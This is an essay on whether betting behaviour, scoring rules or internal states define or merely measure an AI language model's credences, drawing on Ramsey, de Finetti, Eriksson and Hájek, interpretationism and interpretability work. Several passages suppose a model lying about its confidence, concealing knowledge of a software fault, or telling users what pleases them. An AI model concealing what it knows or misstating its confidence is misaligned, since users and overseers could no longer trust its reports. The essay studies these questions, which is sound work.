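# Can Elicited Behaviour Define What an AI System Believes?

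## What it means to elicit a degree of belief

A doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a large language model and asks whether the patient has a certain disease. The model writes "70 per cent". One view is that this number is the model's belief, because for such a system, believing something to degree 0.7 consists in answering that way. Another is that the number measures the belief, as a thermometer measures temperature, in which case it could differ from what the model believes even if it is accurate about the patient. A third is that the model has no opinion about the patient and writes "70 per cent" only because such phrases tend to follow such questions in medical writing.

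Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. It runs from 0, when a person is certain the proposition is false, to 1, when they are certain it is true. Elicitation is any procedure that obtains a credence from behaviour, such as asking for a number, offering bets or observing choices. The theory of elicitation dates from the 1920s and 1930s and was originally about people.

### Ramsey's choices and de Finetti's price

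Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the subjective theory of probability independently. Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and was the first to publish, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. Both took probability to be a particular person's degree of belief, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities to rain tomorrow.

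That left the problem of attaching a number to the belief. Ramsey thought it plainly false that a strong belief is one that comes with a strong feeling, since people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. When Gillies cuts a slice of bread, for example, he is very sure that it will not poison him, but no sensation accompanies the certainty. Ramsey also imagined a "psychogalvanometer" that would measure belief directly from the body, but nobody had one. He settled on defining the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. In this sense, anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

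But actions depend on wants as well as beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may hate getting wet. Ramsey's method separates the two, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs its steps. The method begins with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers sun tomorrow to snow, but does not care which of two gambles she gets: one brings sun if heads and snow if tails, and the other brings the reverse. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would prefer the one she thought more likely to bring sun.

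The coin now serves to build a scale of desirability. Give sun the value 1 and snow the value 0. Any outcome that she would as soon have as the coin gamble between them gets 0.5, a further coin gamble between that outcome and sun fixes 0.75, and the scale can become as fine as anyone likes. Her credence in any other proposition X then follows from a single indifference. If she is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if it is false, then

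P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)]

where u is the desirability of each outcome. So if an outcome worth 0.7 seems to her exactly as good as a gamble that brings sun if X is true and snow if it is false, her credence in X is 0.7. The method takes for granted that she chooses whatever has the best expected consequences. Ramsey did not try to prove this. He called it a useful approximation, and Bradley thinks it fair to treat it as the background theory that any measurement needs.

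De Finetti's version is much simpler. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, imagined a person who names the price of a bet that returns 100 liras if an event occurs. If the person names 30 liras, the "betting ratio" is 0.30, and the person must then be willing to take either side of the bet, paying 30 liras for the chance of 100 or accepting 30 liras and owing 100 if the event happens. In 1937 he defined the probability that a person gives an event as the rate p at which the person would exchange a sum S that depends on the event for the certain sum pS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a modern version, in which a credence of p in an event means that p units of utility is the price at which the person would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Utility is the person's own measure of how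 good an outcome is, and it replaces liras because a given sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

A person with credence x in rain expects a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, to return x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, so they would price it at £x. The betting definition reverses this inference and defines the person's credence by the price.

The person must not know which side of the bet they will take. Gillies compares them to a share dealer. If the dealer knows that a customer wants to sell, he will quote a price a little below what he thinks the shares are worth, and if he knows the customer wants to buy, a little above. He has reason to quote his real valuation only if he doesn't know which the customer wants. The procedure is practicable, at least for football. De Finetti asked his students and the porter to name betting quotients for Italian matches, and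 the porter nearly always did best.

Fair prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and a person prices bets that pay 100 liras on each result at 40, 20 and 30 liras. A competitor can buy all three for 90 liras and collect 100 whatever happens. If the prices add up to 110, the competitor sells all three instead. Only prices that sum to 100 protect the person from a certain loss, and de Finetti derived the addition law of probability from this argument.

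### Defining a quantity and measuring it

The phrase "by definition" adds a further claim to the arithmetic. An operational definition identifies a quantity with the result of a specified measuring procedure, so the procedure cannot give a wrong result. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, uses the metre as an example. If a certain rod in Paris defines the metre, nobody can discover that the rod is slightly short. A voltmeter, by contrast, can misread a battery's voltage, because the battery has that voltage before anyone connects the meter. Berkovitz concludes that one operation cannot both constitute a quantity and measure it.

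Scholars disagree about which of these de Finetti had in mind. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call the betting interpretation "an instance of operationalism", and there is good textual support for that. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, quotes a passage of 1937 in which de Finetti held that a notion is an empty word until someone knows how to verify statements that use it, as Einstein did for simultaneity with light signals. Berkovitz disagrees, relying on the later writings, where de Finetti worried that people do not value money in proportion to its amount and that facing a bookmaker gives them reasons to misstate their probabilities. Neither worry makes sense if the bet creates the probability, because then there is nothing to misstate. Berkovitz's reading seems right about the later work, though Berkovitz concedes that some of de Finetti's sentences read most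 naturally as operational definitions.

Ramsey's position is clearer. He compared a degree of belief to a time interval, which has no precise meaning until somebody specifies how to measure it. But Bradley concludes that he "was no operationalist", because he saw that nobody can design a procedure for measuring belief without a fairly rich idea of what belief is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring belief to weighing a lump of iron. Describing the lump's mass as "2 kilograms" reflects a convention about balancing it against copies of a standard weight, but the lump would have the same mass if there were no people to weigh it. A bet could be the balance on which credences are weighed. The textbook rejects the betting interpretation, however, partly because making a bet can change the belief being measured.

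The distinction has practical consequences for the doctor. Suppose she rewords her question and the model now writes "40 per cent". If the answer defines the credence, neither number is wrong about the model. The two wordings are different procedures that define different quantities, and someone has to decide which quantity to call belief. If the answer measures a credence, at least one number is inaccurate (unless the new wording changed the credence itself), and it makes sense to look for the cause.

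### The quadratic scoring rule

To address the problem of the bookmaker, de Finetti removed him. Berkovitz reports that de Finetti's later work used a variant of the Brier score, which grades a forecast by its squared error. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected payment for a reported probability is highest when the report equals the reporter's credence.

Let p be the person's credence in an event and q the probability that the person reports. The payment is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. The expected payment, by the person's own lights, is

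E(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

and its derivative with respect to q is

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q).

The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so a person maximises their expected payment by honestly reporting q = p. There is no opponent to outwit. For a person whose credence is 0.7, the calculations are as follows.

| Report q | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
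|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The squares are essential. If the rule instead paid q when the event happens and 1 − q when it does not, a person with a credence of 0.7 would have an expected payment of 0.3 + 0.4q. That amount keeps rising with q, so the person would do best to claim certainty. The table also shows that the quadratic rule penalises small misreports only slightly. Overstating a credence by 0.1 lowers the expected payment by 0.01 units, and someone with even a slight outside reason to sound confident could easily accept that loss. The derivation also applies only to a reporter who has a credence and wants the payment, and we cannot assume either of a language model.

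### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These estimates are its output probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the model computes them. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them using other tokens in the text. A list computed at one layer is called an activation. From the last of these lists, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

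To write text, the program draws one token in a lottery weighted by the output probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the draw may give "David", and the next draw "Fincher". This is sampling, and because of it the same question can receive different answers on different runs. The user can also set a parameter called temperature, T, which divides the logits before the conversion. A token k with logit x_k gets the probability

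p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. Say that at T = 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 in reply to the doctor. At T = 0.5 "yes" has about 0.84, and at T = 2 about 0.60, though the network has computed exactly the same logits. Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature is the right one for inferring credences, it is the value used in training, typically 1.

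Several different numbers could be taken as the model's confidence. One is the reported probability, which the model writes when someone asks how likely something is. Another is the share of "yes" answers when a researcher asks the question a hundred times. A third is the output probability of the token "True" after a statement that the patient has the disease. These numbers need not agree. For example, a model may write "70 per cent" on all of a hundred runs, in which case it is close to certain to write that answer, even though the answer expresses doubt.

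Training determines the output probabilities. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over vast quantities of internet text and adjusts its parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The network learns a great deal about the world this way, because text that begins "Paris is the capital of" usually continues correctly. But it is trained to predict the text, whether or not the text is true. On a page written by people who think the earth is flat, a good predictor should give a high probability to a next sentence that agrees with them.

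Developers then train most models further using rewards. The model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score may depend on whether a calculation is correct or whether a rater liked the tone. After this stage, the output probabilities reflect what earned reward as well as how a document would be likely to continue.

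### The behaviourist and mentalist readings

Whether any of these numbers could be a credence depends on what credences are, and Keeling and Street describe two traditions. Behaviourists treat a credence as a construct derived from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. The theorem doesn't require those credences to exist as separate items in the person's head. Mentalists think a credence is a real state of mind that, together with desires, causes the choices. They can allow a machine to have credences, provided the same kind of state can exist in silicon as well as nerve tissue.

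The choice between these readings only partly matches the choice between defining and measuring. A behaviourist who derives credences from a whole pattern of choices can still treat one reply as poor evidence of that pattern, and a mentalist can use bets to measure credences. Ramsey seems to have changed his view. In 1926 he described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, which sounds mentalist, but his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading of probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

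Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. One of their reasons is that these scientists cite reported confidence and the frequency of answers, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. The scientists' stated aims are better evidence, since their choice of measures could just show that few of them have thought about the matter. Many want honest systems, and Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could give well-calibrated answers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. (Answers are calibrated if, for instance, about 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 70 per cent are true.) The warning makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that the imitation doesn't express. Keeling and Street themselves find it plausible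 that language models have credences, but they regard the evidence as inconclusive and doubt that present techniques would track any credences that exist.

A hospital may not care whether a model's stated probability reflects a credence. If the disease turns up in about 70 per cent of the cases in which the model writes "70 per cent", the number is useful for deciding whom to test. But whether the model has a credence matters for whether it can lie. A doctor who tells a patient "70 per cent" while being all but sure of the disease has lied, because her words contradict what she believes. A model that writes the same words can be lying only if it, too, has a credence that they contradict. If the written answer defined the credence, no answer could misstate it, and a model could never lie about how confident it was. A behaviourist who looks at choices has more evidence than the written answer.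 If a model writes "70 per cent" and then orders treatment that would be reasonable only at 95 per cent, it has given two different indications of its credence. A mentalist would want to know which state inside the network produced the order, and whether the same state was present when the model wrote the number.

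## Philosophical arguments over defining belief by behaviour

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *What Are Degrees of Belief?* criticises the betting definition at length, as part of a wider challenge to a common defence of probabilism, the thesis that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. The defence first defines credences, then shows that anything fitting the definition must obey those laws. De Finetti's argument about football bets supplies the second step, but it proves nothing about credences if credences aren't prices. Eriksson and Hájek contend that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what credences are.

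### Thermometers, team owners and puritans

Defining a belief as the price a person names for a bet has the same problem as defining temperature as whatever a thermometer reads. A thermometer can be wrong, as when one left in the sun reads too high. Limiting the definition to thermometers in good order makes it circular, because a thermometer is in good order when its readings match the temperature. Similarly, a defender of the betting definition would want to ignore the price a drunk man names, on the grounds that drink made it depart from what he really thinks. That explanation assumes he has a belief separate from the price, which the definition rules out.

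Eriksson and Hájek also consider a team owner who bets on the team out of loyalty. Suppose he thinks the team has a 30 per cent chance of winning and pays £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it wins. Under the betting definition, his credence is then 0.6. A defender can answer that he bought two things, a ticket worth £30 to him and a show of loyalty worth another £30. That is surely right, but nobody could divide the £60 that way without knowing, from something other than the bet, that his credence was 0.3.

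A puritan who thinks gambling is sinful refuses all bets, but she still has opinions about the weather and takes an umbrella when the clouds are dark. De Finetti's original procedure would require her to name a price for a bet on rain. If she names one under protest, it may reflect her wish to end the conversation more than her view of how likely rain is.

The umbrella example suggests widening the evidence from bets to all of a person's preferences. Eriksson and Hájek object by imagining a Zen Buddhist monk who is indifferent among all things. He looks across a valley and believes that there is a mountain on the other side, but he has no preferences for the belief to guide. If such a monk is conceivable, belief cannot be defined in terms of preferences. This is their most ambitious case, but also the least secure. Someone who sides with Ramsey could ask what makes it true that the monk believes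 in the mountain, given that he would never walk round it or mention it. A defender of the case could reply that the monk would be surprised to find the mountain gone, and that surprise is not a preference. A language model trained only to predict text may be the closest thing to the monk that anyone has built, since it holds a lot of information about mountains and it is unclear whether it prefers anything.

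A bet also depends on beliefs other than the one it is supposed to define. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure of rain but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the bookmaker will pay up. If she thinks the two are unconnected, she will offer 40p for a bet that pays £1. We can't work out her credence in rain from the 40p unless we also know her credence that the bookmaker will pay. The betting definition makes that second credence the price of another bet, with another bookmaker she may not trust either, so the definition is either circular or requires an endless series of bets.

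Eriksson and Hájek's last argument is that beliefs should explain behaviour. If someone pays 70p for a bet on rain, we naturally explain this by saying she was 70 per cent confident it would rain. The same confidence explains why she moved the picnic indoors. If her credence simply is her willingness to pay 70p, it can't explain the payment, any more than a pill's power to cause sleep explains why people who take it fall asleep. The belief should be something that produces the bet. A behaviourist can reply that we do explain a broken glass by its fragility, which is only a disposition to break. That is fair, but the explanation is thin, and a fuller one would describe the glass's structure.

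Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a primitive concept, meaning that we should not expect to define it in terms of anything else. We can still say a lot about it, because a theory of rational belief and decision describes how credences respond to evidence and combine with desires to produce choices. This seems reasonable for people, whom we already take to have credences, but it is less helpful for a language model. A doctor who wants to know whether a model's "70 per cent" expresses a credence needs a way to recognise credences in an unfamiliar kind of system, which calling the concept primitive does not provide.

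### Measuring without defining

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the definition but held that betting behaviour measures a person's credences, a view Eriksson and Hájek also criticise. The thermometer argument does not work against this view, since everyone agrees that measurements can be wrong. The loyal owner's bets are then an inaccurate measurement of credence, and the puritan's case provides no measurement.

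But a theory of measurement doesn't identify what is being measured. People trust thermometers partly because instruments that work on different principles, such as the expansion of mercury and the resistance of a wire, agree closely, and because physics explains the cases where they disagree. Anyone who says that a bet measures a language model's credence therefore needs other ways to measure the same quantity, and an explanation of why the methods disagree when they do.

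Berkovitz defends de Finetti by arguing that he never meant to give a reductive definition of probability, one stated entirely in other terms. In 1937 de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability, but he had lost that confidence by the time he turned to scoring rules. Berkovitz reads him as an instrumentalist, who regards probabilities as tools for coping with uncertainty and judges them by how useful they are. One sign of this is that his scoring rule never penalises a degree of expectation about an event nobody could ever verify, because such an expectation has no use. According to Berkovitz, the theory's basic notion is expectation, which de Finetti left undefined. If so, de Finetti's view is close to Eriksson and Hájek's.

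Berkovitz also works out a case that shows why the difference between defining and measuring matters for scoring rules. Suppose someone expects rain to degree 0.8 and a dry day to degree 0.4. These add up to 1.2, so they break the addition law. If she reports d for rain under the quadratic rule, her expected penalty is proportional to

0.8(1 − d)² + 0.4d²

which is smallest when d = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The same reasoning gives a report of about 0.33 for a dry day. Her two reports add up to 1 although the expectations behind them do not. If the reports defined her credences, she would be perfectly coherent. If they measure something, the procedure has hidden her incoherence, which is worth remembering when a model's answers to a scored question look tidy.

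Both defences succeed, I think it is fair to say, only by giving up the claim that behaviour in a single procedure defines belief.

### Interpretationism

The owner, the puritan and the untrustworthy bookmaker are all problems for the betting definition because it is based on one bet at a time. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of everything it does. The view comes mainly from the American philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett.

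Davidson imagined an interpreter who must work out a stranger's language and beliefs together. The stranger's words are evidence of his beliefs only if the interpreter knows what they mean, and the interpreter can learn what they mean only by assuming that the stranger is mostly right and consistent. Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He required, among other things, that the beliefs and desires make sense of Karl's behaviour and that the beliefs be reasonable given Karl's experience. Lewis also took beliefs to be inner states with a typical set of causes and effects, so he only partly fits the view that behaviour defines belief. Dennett started from prediction. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett held that any system whose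 behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025).

This view defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (first posted in 2024, published in 2026), quote Robert Stalnaker's formulation. Roughly, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This circularity is harmless because the two definitions work like a pair of equations such as x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, which each relate x to y and together determine both.

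This deals with most of Eriksson and Hájek's cases. Suppose the loyal owner pays £60 for his ticket in public, but quietly declines to book a hotel for the next round and sells his own seats for it. An interpreter who considers all of this will probably attribute to him a credence of 0.3 and a fondness for public displays. The puritan's umbrella and a gambler's wariness of bookmakers also count as evidence. Beliefs can also help explain behaviour, because an interpretation based on a hundred past choices can predict the next one. The monk's case remains a problem, and an interpretationist more or less has to say that the monk has no beliefs.

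A harder problem is that several sets of credences may fit the same behaviour. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contains a neat example. One agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values a bet at its expected return, so she pays 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains. A second agent has a credence of 0.6, but he is cautious and gives a credence of 0.6 the weight in decisions that she gives to 0.5. He pays 50p too. The general recipe changes each of her credences p into

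c = p − (1/10) sin(3πp)

and then gives him exactly the attitude to risk that changes c back into p when he decides. The two agents make the same choice between any pair of gambles. His credence in a dry day is also 0.6, so he breaks the addition law, although other versions of the example avoid this. Similar trouble arises if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world, as when exchange rates make a prize in dollars and a prize in yen worth different amounts in different states.

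The draft contrasts two responses, which roughly match the behaviourist and mentalist readings of credence. Constructivists see no real difference between the two agents, since their preferences are the same. Realists think the agents could still differ in what they think about rain, but they needn't treat every change of numbers as a difference in belief. Multiplying all of someone's credences by ten is like changing from metres to centimetres, whereas swapping a credence of 0.5 for a credence of 0.6 plus caution seems to describe a different state of mind. An interpretationist can prefer the simpler description, or accept that there is sometimes no fact about which is right. The second answer would be uncomfortable if a language model avoided a risky recommendation, since developers would like to know whether it doubts the recommendation will work or has only learned to be cautious.

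### Interpreting language models

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's statement of the view, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The words "sufficiently well" allow for mistakes and odd behaviour, but someone has to decide how much to tolerate, and two interpretationists with the same data could draw the line in different places.

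In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that a model resembles a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on meaning that people put into the original texts. But models sometimes coin a new name for a new thing, and no earlier human text could have given the name that reference. This is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions, because it can then intend the name to refer to that thing. Lederman and Mahowald present this explanation as an option open to interpretationists, without claiming that models do have such states.

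*AI Wellbeing* gives an example of behaviour that invites interpretation. An agent built on a language model organises a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It spends its day in many conversations, and little besides the goal of holding a party connects them or explains why the party gradually took shape.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They test models against interpretationism and its rival, representationalism, without committing to either. They first conclude that producing text can count as acting, since a person who could only type might still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to share a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had earlier played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's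 offer stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategy in this sort of adjustment. This seems to me weak evidence of strategy, since earlier text changes a model's later output in many ways, whether or not there is a plan behind it.

Agents that write software are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code across many files, run tests and change the plan when the tests fail. We naturally describe such an agent as believing that a function is broken and wanting to repair it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts about this description. The user sets the agent's goals, and the agent keeps no memories between sessions. Its behaviour may also come from a patchwork of influences, including pretraining, later training and the user's instructions, rather than from a single set of goals. The first two doubts are not very persuasive. Employees pursue goals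 that other people set, and a man with severe amnesia still believes he is in a hospital while looking at the ward. The third is more serious because it casts doubt on the claim that one set of beliefs and desires predicts what the agent does.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, although that raises the question of which entity holds the belief. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers, in which case a model may say things it does not believe. This second reply needs independent support, because if an interpreter may explain every contradiction as a lie, no pattern of answers could count against the model's having beliefs. The reply becomes testable if the supposed wish to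 please also predicts when the model will change its answer, for example after a user has stated an opinion.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a bolder conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) without relying on interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as arguing directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires. The argument relies on connections between mental capacities: something that answers a question knows the answer, and something that knows the answer believes it. Behaviour is therefore evidence of belief on their account, and they need not claim that belief consists in behaviour. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Cappelen and Dever use a list of eight typical features for desire. A system that desires something tends,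 for example, to act to bring it about, to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, and to notice information about it. A system needs only enough of the eight features to count as desiring something. Sceptics will object to the premise that models answer questions. They can grant that a model produces text which people use as an answer, but deny that it "answers" in the sense that requires knowledge.

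### Representationalism

Representationalists think that behaviour is not enough for belief. To believe that it is raining, a system must have an internal state that represents rain and plays the right causal role in what the system does. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, holds that a mental representation must have real causal powers and that its effects must follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning. For example, a belief that it is raining should combine with a wish to stay dry to produce a search for an umbrella.

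Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the first requirement with Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Li's team then trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

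That result alone doesn't show whether the model or the probe was working out the board position. The activations might have contained only a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to compute the position. So Li and colleagues changed the activations to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but it isn't yet evidence of belief, since a state could track a board and guide predictions about legal moves without combining with any desires.

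Fodor's theory is mostly about all-or-nothing belief, whereas credence comes in degrees. A representationalist account of credence would need an internal quantity that varies with the strength of the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think that Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) may have found such a quantity. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of symbols from a process whose hidden states affect which symbols appear. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities after each symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the networks' activations encoded these probabilities in a geometrical arrangement that matched the theoretical prediction, even when the correct arrangement was a complicated fractal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the encoded information as, in effect, the network's credences. The result comes from artificial data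 generated by a known process, so it gives little guidance on where to look for a chatbot's credence that a patient has a disease.

They think the representationalist has an easier task than the interpretationist, because researchers have perfect access to the inside of a model. Researchers can record every activation, which nobody can do with a brain, but understanding the recordings is harder. Representationalists also have to deal with instability. If an internal state guides behaviour under one wording of a question but has no effect under another, it is doubtful that the state is a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed that a belief state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model.

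### The lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently but, in his view, have no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, which is possible in principle because there are only finitely many. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass any conversation test that stays within that length, but it only looks up stored replies.

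Block's argument was about intelligence, but it applies to belief with little change. If the machine and a well-read doctor would give the same replies to every question about a disease, an interpretationist who considers only the replies must attribute the same beliefs to both. Yet the doctor has some state that represents the disease and affects her answers to hundreds of questions, whereas the machine has hundreds of separate entries with nothing in common except that the programmers wrote them.

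One reply is that no such machine could exist. If only ten continuations made sense after each token, a table of exchanges 100 tokens long would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Language models also don't seem to work this way. The Othello experimenters chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model did just as well on those games. They also cite a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which, for example, 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. At first the network memorised the examples, scoring 100 per cent on them and poorly on new ones. Later it learned a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and rotating, and then lost the memorised answers.

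These findings are good evidence against the claim that language models only repeat stored text. They don't refute Block's argument, because it is about what belief and intelligence are. A machine that could never be built can still be a counterexample to a definition, just as a figure nobody has drawn can be a counterexample to a definition of "triangle". The findings do support a weaker claim, that in practice any system with sufficiently rich behaviour will have some suitable internal organisation. If that is right, behaviour is good evidence of belief even though it doesn't define it.

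An interpretationist can also accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and does not require them to be conscious, sentient or intelligent. They were not replying to Block, but an interpretationist could use their point to reply that the machine has beliefs without intelligence, and that this seems absurd only because people expect the two to go together. I doubt this will persuade anyone who shares Block's intuition about the table. It does show that the intuition needs more support, since an argument against the machine's intelligence is not automatically an argument against its beliefs.

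### Belief and acceptance

Like behaviour, a system's internals can't settle everything about what it believes. Friedman and Duede make this point using Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. An engineer may accept that a cable will snap at half its rated load, and design a bridge accordingly, while being nearly certain that it won't. She wouldn't accept this if she were hanging a picture.

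Researchers might find a state inside a model that is active when the model treats a statement as true. Even if the state affects the output, occurs in conversations on many subjects and mostly fits with other states like it, the model might either believe the statement or merely accept it. Friedman and Duede propose distinguishing the two by varying the circumstances. If the stakes go up while the evidence stays the same, an acceptance may change, but a belief should not. If the evidence changes, a belief should change with it. Researchers can't tell belief from acceptance using one set of activations, because the difference lies in how the state behaves across many situations.

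It is similarly difficult to tell what a state represents. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting what most experts believe instead of truth, since the two coincide for nearly all the statements in an ordinary data set. With Othello-GPT, researchers got very different results depending on whether they classified the squares by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede worry that researchers will find their own concepts in a model instead of the ones it uses.

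The examples given for putting behaviour first in the study of models seem to support a more modest conclusion. Representationalists already say that a belief must play a certain causal role, and they have to observe what a state does to discover its role. Researchers could also track the internal state while they raise the stakes or change the evidence, which would tell them more than the answers alone. The two sides still disagree about whether systems that behave identically in every possible situation could have different beliefs, but they need the same data for many experiments.

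### What evidence could settle

If credence is defined by betting behaviour, a well-conducted betting experiment settles what a model's credence is. Eriksson and Hájek instead treat credence as primitive, meaning that it isn't defined in terms of anything else. On their view, betting prices, stated answers and internal states could all support the same estimate of a model's credence, though no single result would prove by definition that the model has credences.

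Experiments can test one claim of interpretationism. If a model believes to degree 0.7 that a patient has a disease, that should help predict its answers to new questions. Smolin and Wilder's procedure infers a single number from some of a model's answers and uses it to predict the rest. They have to restrict how the number may relate to the answers, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. One restriction is that a higher degree of belief in the disease should never make the model less likely to choose the action appropriate for the disease. If these predictions kept failing whenever someone reworded the question, an interpretationist would have good reason to deny that the model had a stable belief.

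Representationalists look in a model's activations for a state that carries the relevant information, then change that state and see whether the model's answers and decisions change in a way that makes sense. They can also allow for latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds but does not reveal in its answers. For example, a model might deny knowing about a software fault while avoiding calls to the faulty function. An interpretationist could agree that the model knows about the fault, because avoiding the function is also behaviour. The two views differ only if the concealment is perfect. If the model spoke and acted in every possible situation as though there were no fault, an interpretationist would say that it did not believe there was one. A representationalist would want to know whether information about the fault still affected the model's internal processing, and if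 it did not, would also have little reason to call it a belief.

The opposite case would divide interpretationists and representationalists more sharply. Suppose one set of beliefs predicted everything a model did, but years of searching found no corresponding internal states. Interpretationists would say that the model had those beliefs. Representationalists could not simply say that it lacked them, because the search might have failed for lack of better tools.

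## What bets and scoring rules assume, and why trained models break the assumptions

A bet is evidence of a credence only if the respondent's best choice depends on the credence in a known way. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if the best choice is to report honestly. The quadratic scoring rule has this property when five conditions hold. The respondent must want the payment, expect to get it, and value it equally in every state of the world. She must have no other stake in what she reports, and being asked must not change what she believes.

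Suppose a hospital uses the rule to pay a doctor for her probability that a patient has a disease. Her credence is p, and each unit of payment is worth v to her if the patient has the disease and w if not. The expected value of reporting q is

E(q) = pv[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)w[1 − q²]

and her best report is

q = pv / [pv + (1 − p)w].

If v and w are equal, this is just p. If both are zero, because she doesn't care about the money or is sure the hospital will never pay, all reports are equally good and she has no reason to be honest. If she thinks there is an even chance that the hospital will pay, whatever the diagnosis, v and w both halve and her best report is still p. Distrust affects a bet more, since the same doubt about a bookmaker would halve the price she offered.

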